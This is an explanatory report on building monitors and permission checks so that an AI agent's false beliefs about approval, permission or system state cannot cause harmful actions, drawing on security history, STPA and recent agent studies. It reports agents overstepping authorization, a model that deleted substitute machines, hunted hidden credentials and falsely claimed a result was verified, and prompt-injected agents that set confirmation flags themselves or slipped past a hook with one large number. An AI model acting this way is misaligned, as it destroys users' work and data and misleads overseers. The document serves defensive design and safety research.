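# Designing AI agent systems so that an agent's mistaken beliefs cannot cause harmful actions

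## What it means to separate an agent's beliefs from its power to act

An AI agent consists of a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, the text the model works from (its context), its memory and its running code. A chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, while an agent can act by issuing tool calls. These are requests to do something outside the agent, such as run a command, send a payment or delete a file. Other software carries out the request, and the resulting change outside the agent is called the effect. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that divides the work between two programs. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a server, which offers the tools, and a host, the application in which the user works, which runs the model and forwards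 its tool calls.

An agent acts on what its context and memory contain, and some of that may be false. A misbelief is a false representation, in the agent's context or memory, of approval, permission or the state of the world, whatever its cause. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) uses "belief" for a stored proposition that is available when the agent selects an action. This report uses the word in the same sense, which does not imply consciousness. The engineering problem is to build the system around the agent so that a misbelief cannot by itself produce an effect.

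### One deletion and three false beliefs

In a hypothetical case, a company asks its operations agent to cut storage costs by removing unused test volumes (a volume is a virtual disk). The agent finds vol-17, which holds the company's live customer orders. An old inventory page lists vol-17 as a test volume, which it was until a team reused it. An engineer wrote in a chat thread that the company could probably delete vol-17 if nobody needed it, and the agent's notes record this remark as an approval. The agent also holds a credential that the company issued for work on test volumes. The storage service accepts that credential for every volume in the account, so the agent concludes that it covers this deletion. The agent then requests the deletion, which is reasonable given the information it has.

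Each of the three beliefs concerns a different kind of fact. An approval is a decision about one particular action. A permission is a standing arrangement, recorded as a grant that states who may do what, within which limits and until when. The state of the world is everything else the action depends on, here what vol-17 contains and who is using it. These are worth distinguishing because the facts are found in different places and go out of date separately. An engineer may really have approved the deletion of vol-17 last winter, but that approval would not make the deletion safe once the volume held customer orders.

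Researchers have described all three kinds. For approval, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes scenarios in which the user asks whether something is feasible, requests a draft or states a condition, and the agent takes this as authorization to execute. *AIRGuard* (2026) covers permission, under the name "authority confusion": the agent treats content that an attacker has influenced as sufficient justification for a side effect. For instance, a well-formed email address in a document the agent has read may belong to someone who should not receive the file being sent. An agent can also form false beliefs about the world without an attacker. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent whose work is correct is falsely told that the work is broken. If it believes this, it may damage the work by trying to repair it. The accusation can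 come from a mistaken colleague or from the agent's own fabricated history.

### The design rule

Write $b$ for what the agent's context and memory represent about approval, permission and the world. The agent turns $b$ into a proposed action $u$, such as "delete vol-17". Write $s$ for the authoritative state, meaning the stored facts about permissions, approvals and resources that the agent cannot write. A monitor stands between the proposal and the effect, and it decides as follows:

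$$\text{Outcome}(u, s, b) = \begin{cases} \text{execute } u & \text{if } P(u, s) \text{ holds} \\ \text{refuse } u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The predicate $P$ takes only $u$ and $s$, so for fixed $u$ and $s$ the outcome must be the same for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$. If two agents both propose to delete vol-17, they get the same result even if one is certain that the deletion was approved and the other has doubts.

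For the storage volume, $P$ could be a conjunction with one condition for each kind of misbelief:

$$P(u, s) = \text{Granted}(u, s) \wedge \text{Approved}(u, s) \wedge \text{StateFits}(u, s)$$

*Granted* holds if the permission record contains a current grant that lets this agent delete this volume. *Approved* holds if the approval record contains a decision on deleting this exact volume. *StateFits* holds if the storage service's own data show that the volume is a test volume and that no machine is using it. All three conditions are false for vol-17, and a single false condition would be enough to stop the deletion.

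Some published designs come close to this formula. *Faramesh* (2026) defines authorization as a pure function of an action, the active policies and the relevant system state, so identical inputs give identical outcomes. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) computes a decision from a tool call, a "passport" that holds the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules, with no model inference. Both emphasize determinism, which is useful for audits but is a weaker property than independence from $b$. For example, a function that executes every request marked "approved" is deterministic even if the agent added the mark because of a mistaken belief. In *Before the Tool Call*, the tool call also includes its context, so anyone who builds on that definition has to check whether the agent writes any of that context.

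The belief $b$ still selects $u$, but the rule limits which effects the agent can cause in a given state to $\{u : P(u, s) \text{ holds}\}$. A mistaken belief can lead the agent to choose the wrong member of that set, but it cannot enlarge the set. Suppose that vol-18 really is an idle test volume, with a grant and an approval for its deletion, and that it holds the only copy of last week's test results. If $P$ contains no condition about test results, the monitor will allow the deletion. The rule also depends on $s$ being correct. If the storage service itself still lists vol-17 as an idle test volume, *StateFits* passes, and only the other two conditions protect the customer orders.

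Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *KAIROS*, a monitor for coding agents, using the terms confinement and authorization. Confinement means that no effect leaves the agent's environment until the monitor releases it. Their design guarantees this however the agent behaves, provided that the isolation holds and the monitor covers every channel out. Authorization means releasing the right effects. They do not guarantee that, because it depends on the operator's policy and on the judgment of whoever decides the cases the policy leaves open.

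Marsden and colleagues came close to testing the rule directly. They built a simulated mining settlement in which a ledger accepts or refuses every attempted act based on the state of the world, regardless of what the actor believes. They then gave the inhabitants false testimony. Inhabitants set to trust the source believed it and made roughly nine hundred futile attempts per run to act on it. The ledger refused all 5,455 of these attempts, so the false belief wasted a great deal of work but changed nothing in the accepted record. The experiment covers one designed world with a handful of runs per condition. The inhabitants that stored these beliefs were deterministic programs, and nobody tested a capable agent that searches for a way around the ledger.

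### Where the idea comes from

The monitor in the formula is a good deal older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's answer. The system should limit each program's references to other programs and data to those authorized "by an external authority" for the user on whose behalf it runs. The panel's name for the component that enforces this was the reference monitor, and it set three requirements for any implementation:

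- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a program can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check while running most of the supervisor, the program that handled input and output for users. The supervisor could not itself serve as the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. An agent platform has much the same defect if its large orchestration layer can bypass the platform's permission check.

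Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, several of which bear directly on mistaken beliefs. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless some condition permits it. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which someone soon complains about, whereas a faulty rule that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result can go stale when authority changes, just as the inventory page went stale when a team reused vol-17. Least privilege gives each program only the privileges its job requires. They justify it mainly by the damage that "an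 accident or error" could do, even without an attacker. A credential limited to test volumes in practice as well as on paper would have saved the customer orders by itself. They also recommend requiring two separate keys where feasible, so that no single accident or deception suffices. The conjunction in $P$ follows that advice as long as its conditions draw on separate records.

A system can check every access and still do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a nearly true story from a commercial timesharing company. A compiler was licensed to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler was licensed to write in that directory, and the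 billing data were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its invoker and its own license, but no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy favored using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and authorize access to it. The user would then have had to supply a token for the output file, and without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

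The operating system's $P$ was wrong because it tested only whether the compiler could write to the file, not on whose behalf it was writing. The storage service makes the same error when it accepts the agent's credential for vol-17. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) treats enterprise agents as confused deputies because a company typically gives its agent far broader access than any individual who sends it requests is entitled to.

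### Three ways a belief gets back in

A builder can write a rule $P(u, s)$ that leaves out the agent's beliefs, $b$, and still end up with a system in which those beliefs determine the outcome. The beliefs can re-enter through an argument the agent supplies, memory the monitor relies on, or the description an approver reads.

Suppose the delete tool takes a volume identifier and a field, confirm=true. The field is part of $u$, so a monitor that relies on it still satisfies the formula, because its decision doesn't depend on $b$ once $u$ is fixed. Yet the agent set the flag because it believed that someone had approved the deletion. The fix is to split $u$ into a part $e$ that specifies the effect and a part $c$ that contains claims, and to require $P(e, c, s) = P(e, c', s)$ for any two sets of claims $c$ and $c'$. The identifier belongs to $e$ and the flag to $c$. The monitor should check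 $s$ to find out whether anyone approved the deletion.

Yao and colleagues tested how well such a flag prevents unwanted deletions. They connected agents to a server that refused any deletion without confirm=true, then planted an instruction to delete an extra note in the output of a tool that lists notes. In one condition, the tool's description mentioned the flag but the planted text did not. The low-cost models in the test set the flag themselves and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. Yao and colleagues also sampled existing servers and found 168 tools that ask the user by default before a destructive action. When the host cannot relay the question, 100 of these tools fall back on a flag that the model can set.

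An agent's memory is harder to recognize as a belief because it looks like a record. In experiments with no attacker, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had language models maintain a memory of changing permissions and compared it with the true history. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor, and later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing system with no authority over permissions then lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The model copies that category into the stored permission, and an order for reception refreshments now appears authorized. They define the failure as an action $a$ for which $A(S, a) = 0$ in the true authorization state $S$ while $A_M(M, a) = 1$ according to the memory $M$. With structured memories that the models updated step by step, this happened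 for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. When the memory contained false authority, agents relying on it carried out the unauthorized action in 99.0% of trials.

A stricter check on the memory would not have helped, because $A_M$ is already a deterministic check on structured records and returns "authorized" because the records are wrong. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with the exact state and kept everything else fixed, the resulting unauthorized actions almost disappeared. The same reasoning applies to any store the agent can write to. If the monitor reads a volume's "test" tag and the agent's credential also lets it edit tags, an agent that mistakenly believes vol-17 is a test volume can tag it "test" and then delete it.

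The description an approver reads is the most awkward of the three. The agent may be unable to change the record that holds the approval, but if it wrote the description the approver relied on, its belief still reaches $s$ through the approver's decision. For example, an approver who trusts the request "remove unused test volume vol-17, part of the agreed cleanup" is likely to approve it, even if the agent is wrong about the volume.

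In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) measured how approval decisions change depending on who writes the description that the approver reads. In their worked example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves this out of its description. Fifteen language models served as automated approvers, and all fifteen approved the email based on the agent's description. When trusted code outside the agent's reach generated the description from the actual tool call, all fifteen refused. Across all attacks, the share they caught rose from 0.30 to 0.98. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The results show that any approver, human or model, can use the information only if the description includes it. No people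 took part, so the study did not measure how often a tired engineer would notice the extra address.

### Why not make the agent believe correctly?

The alternative to restricting what an agent can do is to train it to respect its limits, instruct it to verify, or give it more time to think. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their authorization when nothing blocks them from exceeding it. They gave agents 286 tasks in a sandbox where the unauthorized action was deliberately left possible, on the principle that the ability to delete files is not permission to delete them. Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the best combination of model and software still did so in 10.5%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low).

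Part of the difficulty is that the information an agent starts with is often not enough to determine whether an action is authorized. Zhao and Lin write authorization as $A(a, r, W, P)$, a function of the operation, the request, the complete state of the world and the organization's rules. They built pairs of simulated companies in which the same request is authorized in one and forbidden in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it does the work in the first and no harm in the second. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of pairs. Some configurations opened protected records before checking whether they were allowed to, and others refused a large share of legitimate requests.

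Instructions can help a lot, though. On 12 tasks in which reading a record required a prior check, Zhao and Lin told the agents which checks to perform without revealing the results. Success rates had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across the four models tested, and they rose to at least 97.2% for all four. An agent with more accurate beliefs also proposes fewer actions that the monitor has to refuse, and accurate beliefs are the only protection against a bad choice among the actions that $P$ permits. Zhao and Lin therefore want companies to rely on technical enforcement as well as on the agent's own judgment. Instructions make a harmful action less likely but give no structural guarantee against it, a limitation that Hempel and colleagues also point out in prompt-level and model-level defenses against planted instructions. An agent that is wrong about one deletion in a thousand will, over enough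 deletions, delete vol-17 by mistake. Zhao and Lin's instructions also required someone to write down the checks for each task, and once that is done, ordinary code can run most of them before every deletion, whatever the agent believes.

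## Listing the dangerous actions and the beliefs they depend on

A monitor enforces only the conditions that someone has written into $P$, so nothing protected the test results on vol-18. The builder's first job is therefore to list the actions the agent can take, the harm each can do, the beliefs that would lead the agent to take it wrongly, and the source that could show whether each belief is true.

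Safety engineers can already list dangerous actions and the beliefs they depend on with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft. STPA suits agents because it explains accidents by what a controller believed and did, even when nothing broke.

### An accident with no broken part

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that was to slow its descent with engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs signaled touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal, and the software shut down the engines. The lander was still 40 meters up, and it hit the surface at about 80 km/h. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, but the software's requirements did not mention the vibration.

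In STPA's terms, the lander's software was a controller. It issued control actions, such as the engine shutdown, to a controlled process, the descending spacecraft, and received feedback from the leg sensors. It used this feedback to form a process model, meaning the controller's internal beliefs about the process. The accident happened because the process model wrongly indicated that the lander was on the ground. For the storage company, the agent is the controller, the storage account is the controlled process, and a tool call is a control action. The inventory page, the chat thread and the tool outputs are feedback. A mistaken belief is a flaw in the agent's process model.

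A safety check has a process model too. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway, would deploy only if switches on the wheels registered its weight. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft, which ran into a highway embankment. An analysis therefore has to cover the safety check as well as the agent, including the harm that wrongly blocking an action can do.

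### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first lists losses, which are any outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as losing customer orders, and then works back from each loss to hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as "no copy remains of data that someone still needs". The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "at least one copy of data that someone still needs must always remain". Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at first and leaving out causes such as "agent misreads inventory", because naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

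Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what feedback they receive. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw. For example, it might show that the operations agent can delete any volume in the account but has no tool for checking which services use a volume.

In the third step, the analyst goes through each control action and looks for circumstances that make it unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen:

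- The controller does not act when it should. The agent never deletes a volume of personal data that the company has promised to erase.
- It acts when it should not. The agent deletes a volume that a live service is using.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent deletes a volume before the backup has finished.
- It stops too soon or continues too long. The agent opens a network port for a transfer and leaves it open.

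A monitor that can only refuse requests is no help with the unkept promise to erase data, because there is no request to refuse.

Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe control action be described by the true state of the world and not by what the controller believes. "The agent deletes a volume while a live service is using it" is correct. "The agent deletes a volume that it wrongly believes is idle" is a mistake, because the belief is only one possible cause. This rule happens to produce what the monitor needs. If action $u$ is unsafe whenever a condition $C(s)$ holds in the true state $s$, the monitor's rule must satisfy

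$$P(u, s) \Rightarrow \neg C(s)$$

and the agent's belief $b$ does not appear in it. An analyst who wrote the condition in terms of belief would end up with a check on the agent's confidence.

Beliefs enter in the fourth step, where the analyst asks why the unsafe action might occur. Leveson and Thomas give four causes of a flawed process model, and each could mislead the operations agent:

- The feedback is wrong. The old inventory page lists vol-17 as a test volume.
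- The feedback is right, but the controller misreads or ignores it. The engineer wrote that the company could *probably* delete vol-17, and the agent recorded an approval.
- The feedback arrives late or not at all. A team attaches vol-17 to a new service after the agent last looked.
- The feedback does not exist. No record shows whether anyone still needs the data.

The remedy depends on the cause. A builder can replace the inventory page with a direct query to the storage service, but if no record exists, somebody has to create one. The fourth step also covers harm that occurs even when the controller acts correctly, such as when a delete tool matches volumes by prefix and removes vol-170 along with vol-17. A check of only the volume name in the agent's request would miss this.

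Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus many others, at much lower cost. They are also its leading proponents, and software teams have found it harder to use. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) note in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that the method takes expert time that fast-moving projects rarely have. They used a language model to help apply it to a simple assistant that recommends hiking trails. This produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of stakeholders, and they merged the hazards into 50 distinct ones under human supervision. The model's part in finding the hazards took minutes and cost under $2, but developers still had to judge which ones mattered.

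### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has separate tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals why.

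The analysis begins with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely notice, so another loss is a late update. To prevent these losses, notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

No program can enforce the word "private" as it stands, so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into specifications about tool calls and data. All details of an event count as private to anyone not attending it, information derived from those details inherits the restriction, and no email may contain data private to its recipient. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. A component outside the agent then sorts these flows into four tiers:

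- It blocks unacceptable ones, such as private data going into an email.
- It requires some, such as the notice after a change. This deals with the omissions that a purely refusing monitor cannot prevent.
- It allows safe ones without asking.
- It asks the user about the rest.

Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a modeling language whose analyzer searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The analyzer quickly found a sequence that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once they were added. Ordinary rescheduling was still possible under the rules. They had not yet built the component that intercepts real tool calls, and the result depends on private data being labeled correctly.

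The agent in this example may know what the appointment is for and still include it, without believing anything false. Doshi and colleagues derive the requirement from the harmful behavior without listing the agent's beliefs, and their rule works whether or not the agent is mistaken. Listing the beliefs still helps the builder identify which sources the check must consult and which the agent should have consulted first.

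### Mistaken agents and agents that know better

A list that starts from beliefs would miss harmful actions that don't depend on a false belief. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated approver for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and these involve false beliefs to different degrees.

Honest mistakes always depend on a false belief. For example, the agent may think a shared resource is a test resource, or that someone else's code branch is its own. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

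**Overeager behavior** may or may not depend on a mistaken belief. The agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. Another agent in the log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. It may have believed it was allowed to use whatever it found, or it may not have considered permission at all.

In **prompt injection**, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. This can give the agent a false belief, as a forged approval does, or simply redirect it with a command.

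**Misalignment**, in which the agent pursues a goal of its own, requires no misbelief. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice.

We can attribute an action to a mistaken belief if the agent would not have taken it had it known the truth. If it would have acted anyway, it crossed a limit knowingly or without caring about it, and better information would not have prevented the action. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, which fits a rule $P(u, s)$ that leaves out the agent's reasons. Those reasons matter after the refusal, because a mistaken agent can learn from it that vol-17 is in use, while one that is determined to finish may look for another credential or another route. The monitor therefore has to cover the other routes as well.

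It is harder to say how often agents overstep by mistake and how often they do so knowingly. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of runs, and in as many as 26.6% for some combinations of model and software. They overstepped about as often when they completed the task, in 19.1% of those runs. The tests put agents under 14 kinds of pressure. Some work by creating a false belief, such as documentation that describes an old version of a system, an expired instruction that still seems to apply, or a forged policy. Others work without one, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The scoring recorded what agents did and not what they believed, so the 19.2% can't be divided between mistakes and knowing violations. It also doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task was built around a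 pressure to overstep.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks from the same study, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%), so a builder who lists only what an attacker might do will miss many of the cases. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. But in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after its first unauthorized action. A builder therefore shouldn't let the agent decide when it needs to ask.

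OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test that is closer to real work. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol continue from points in past internal coding sessions, using simulated tools, and compared the results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It attributes such behavior mostly to overeagerness and to treating actions as allowed unless they are clearly prohibited. In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes during a task, Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5.

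Three incidents from OpenAI's internal use of Sol show how hard it can be to tell whether a mistaken belief caused a harmful action. In the first, a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it substituted three others without asking, killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. Sol may have believed these were the machines the user meant, or decided that they were acceptable substitutes. A check that compared the machines' identifiers with the approval would have blocked the action in either case. In the second incident, Sol searched hidden caches for credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running, which requires no false belief about the world. In the third, Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and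 verified, knowing that it had not. Any person or agent who relied on the draft would then hold a false belief, although Sol did not.

### The table for the storage agent

Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs by listing its responsibilities, the beliefs each one depends on, and the signals that could inform those beliefs. The table below adapts this to the storage company's agent. The belief column lists what the agent would have to believe for the action to seem right, and the source column lists where the monitor can check that belief.

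| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Belief it depends on | Authoritative source | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List volume names and sizes | Nothing to undo | None that could cause harm | None needed | None for each call |
| Take a snapshot (a stored copy) of a volume | Yes, but it costs money | "The budget covers this" | Billing service | Total stays within the grant's spending limit |
| Change a volume's "test" tag | Yes, but other checks may already have relied on it | "This is a test volume" | The team that owns the volume | Refuse; only the owning team may change it |
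| Detach a volume from a machine | Yes, but a service may fail meanwhile | "No service is using it" | Storage service's traffic data | No recent reads or writes |
| Delete a volume | No, unless a copy exists | "Someone approved this" | Approval record | Approval names this exact volume |
| | | "My permission covers it" | Permission record | Current grant covers this volume |
| | | "It is an unused test volume" | Storage service's own data | Volume is a test volume and no machine is using it |
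| | | "Nobody needs the data" | None | A completed snapshot exists |
| Email the savings report | No | "This address belongs to the finance manager" | Company directory | Address matches a person entitled to the report |

Deletion takes up four rows because it depends on four separate beliefs, and a mistake in any of them could cause a loss. The last belief, that nobody still needs the data, covers the gap that vol-18 exposed. The monitor cannot check it because no database records whether anyone still needs, for example, last week's test results. The company can create such a record, perhaps by having each team set an expiry date for its data, or it can ask a person who would know. It can also reduce the harm from a mistake by requiring a snapshot before deletion, as in the table. The snapshot must then survive long enough for someone to notice the loss, and the agent must not be able to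 delete it.

The rows describe effects rather than commands because an agent can usually produce the same effect in many ways. An agent with a command line can delete vol-17 through the storage tool, a script or a direct request to the storage service, and no list of forbidden commands will cover every way. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for an agent that might do anything. For a general-purpose agent, the practical alternative is to list the things it can affect (storage, money, messages, credentials) and work out which changes to each would be harmful.

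### Which actions need no check

Checking every action causes delays and blocks some harmless actions, and if people do the checking, it also takes their attention. Exempting an action $u$ means setting $P(u, s)$ to true for every state $s$. However likely the agent is to be right, an exemption is therefore justified only if the action could not cause a listed loss in any state the system could be in, with any arguments the agent could supply.

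Existing designs differ on which actions need approval. Anthropic lets its coding agent read and search files without consulting the approver, because doing so changes nothing. It also exempts edits to files inside the project, which people can review through version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the approver unless a narrow rule allows them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a personal assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The categories of concern were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

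These designs treat reading differently, and the stricter approach is safer for an agent that can also send messages. The calendar agent's leak began with harmless-looking access to event details. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an agent looking for a sales target searched outside its workspace and opened a private finance file. A builder can exempt reading if the agent's credential gives access only to material that everyone who receives the agent's output may see. Otherwise, the monitor has to check either what the agent reads or where the information goes.

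An action that seems reversible may also have effects that cannot be undone. Version control restores only what someone has saved to it, so it would not have recovered the unsaved work on the machines that Sol cleaned up. An edit inside a project may change a script that another system runs automatically with broader permissions. Changing the table's "test" tag back is easy, but doing so would not restore a volume deleted in the meantime. An edit is a good candidate for exemption if someone other than the agent can restore the earlier state, and if no check or automatic process acts on the result before a person can review it.

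Some actions do no material harm but still exceed what the user asked for, such as posting a reaction under the user's name. Tasks of this kind accounted for 36.6% of the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues observed. Whether to check such actions depends on whether the company counts their effects as losses. STPA allows either choice, but the company has to make it before deciding which actions to exempt from checks.

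An exemption can also stop being justified when other parts of the system change. If the storage agent gains a tool for posting to a public website, its permission to list volume names may become dangerous, because it could post names that reveal unannounced products. A more capable model may also use an exempt tool in ways its predecessor never tried. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, derives the constraint that the system must detect when a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards were calibrated for, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. For the storage company, that means reviewing the table again whenever the agent gets a new tool, a broader credential or a new model.

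## Placing the check where every effect must pass it

The storage company could write faultless rules for deletion and still lose vol-17. If it builds them into the agent's delete tool, the agent can still write a cleanup script that sends deletion requests straight to the storage service, and the rules never run. A builder therefore has to decide where the check sits as well as what it tests. There are four main positions:

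| Position | What the check sees | What it misses | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Each tool call and its arguments | Anything that code in the process does without using the checked tool | Add the check to every tool and trust all code in the process |
| A gateway for tool calls | The tool name and arguments of each call that passes through it | What a tool or script does once it starts, and calls by other routes | Send every tool through the gateway and block direct connections |
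| The operating system, network or virtual machine boundary | Files, programs and connections that any script uses | What an operation means, such as whether a volume holds live orders | Control the machine and decrypt the agent's web traffic |
| The service that carries out the effect | Every request for that effect, by any route, and the service's own data | What the user asked the agent to do, unless someone supplies this | Control the service or persuade its operator to add the check |

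### Checks on tool calls

The simplest check is a wrapper, code that runs inside the agent's process before each tool call. It receives the call exactly as the agent issued it, but has no more privilege than the agent. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that the agent's process can undo any defense that a library in the same process sets up. Even without an attacker, an agent that can edit its own running code might mistake the check for a bug and remove it.

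A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools, so the agent's code cannot alter it. In the design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the platform also sends the gateway the calling agent's identity, which the gateway uses to select a policy. Since the agent cannot set that identity in the call, it cannot choose a more lenient policy. Hiding a forbidden tool from the agent's list is not enough, because the agent may still be able to call it.

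Neither position reveals much about a call such as "run cleanup.py". A limit on one tool also does not apply to other tools. In experiments on three deployed command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found boundaries that one tool enforced and another did not.

Companies often check actions at several points and expect one policy to work the same way at all of them. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw had built. Its wrapper, gateway, web proxy and hook (a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call) all send the proposed action to the same decision service. The gateway, proxy and hook agreed with the wrapper in all 1,865 comparisons where they could pass the case on.

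The exception was a policy that limited a search to 100 results. When an agent requested an enormous number, the decision service returned a refusal to the wrapper, gateway and proxy. The hook could not convert integers of $2^{53}$ or more, so it never queried the decision service. Depending on the session's settings, it either refused the call without recording a decision or let the call proceed, so an agent could bypass a correct policy by entering one large number.

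The median decision on Shaw's laptop took 39.5 milliseconds with the wrapper, 43.9 with the hook, 54.7 with the proxy and 91.8 with the gateway. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action, so speed is a weak reason to keep the check inside the agent's process.

### Checks on what a program does

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A monitor at this level detects a file deletion whether the agent used a tool, a script or a script that starts another script.

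Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, built such a monitor for coding agents. Linux passes the relevant system calls to AgentBouncer and waits for its answer before carrying them out. AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then looks for a decision in this order:

1. An earlier decision on the same request in the same run.
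2. A fixed profile of 60 records that allow what almost every task needs, such as running system programs.
3. An earlier decision to allow everything in a folder or under a web address.
4. A language model, the arbiter, which reads the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.

The arbiter judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It denies unsafe requests even if they seem necessary, and it must be more certain that a request is safe when the need for it is less clear. Network requests need an extra step because a software download and a password leak both look like an encrypted connection at this level. AgentBouncer therefore forces outgoing traffic through its own proxy, which decrypts web requests and shows the arbiter their address and content.

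The profile and the stored decisions make this practical. An ordinary task required 28,167 decisions on average, and the arbiter made 7.8 of them. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task, which raised the average time from about 60 to 108 seconds. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the arbiter would have taken 25.5 hours per task.

The evaluation of AgentBouncer used 340 attacks planted in task descriptions, tools, scripts and code repositories. In one, a tool checked a code change but also deleted a system password file. Attacks succeeded in 99.41% of cases without a defense and in 10.59% with AgentBouncer. Without attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks under AgentBouncer, about the same as without supervision (71.47%), and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed because of the monitor.

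Defenses that looked only at tool calls did much worse. Drift, which compared each call with a plan, stopped none of the attacks hidden in tools, scripts or repositories. Another defense used a safety classifier and let only 11.47% of attacks succeed, but it blocked so many harmless calls that the agent solved just 1.18% of its tasks. A monitor that watched system events and killed the offending process afterwards acted too late to keep 24 attacks from taking full effect.

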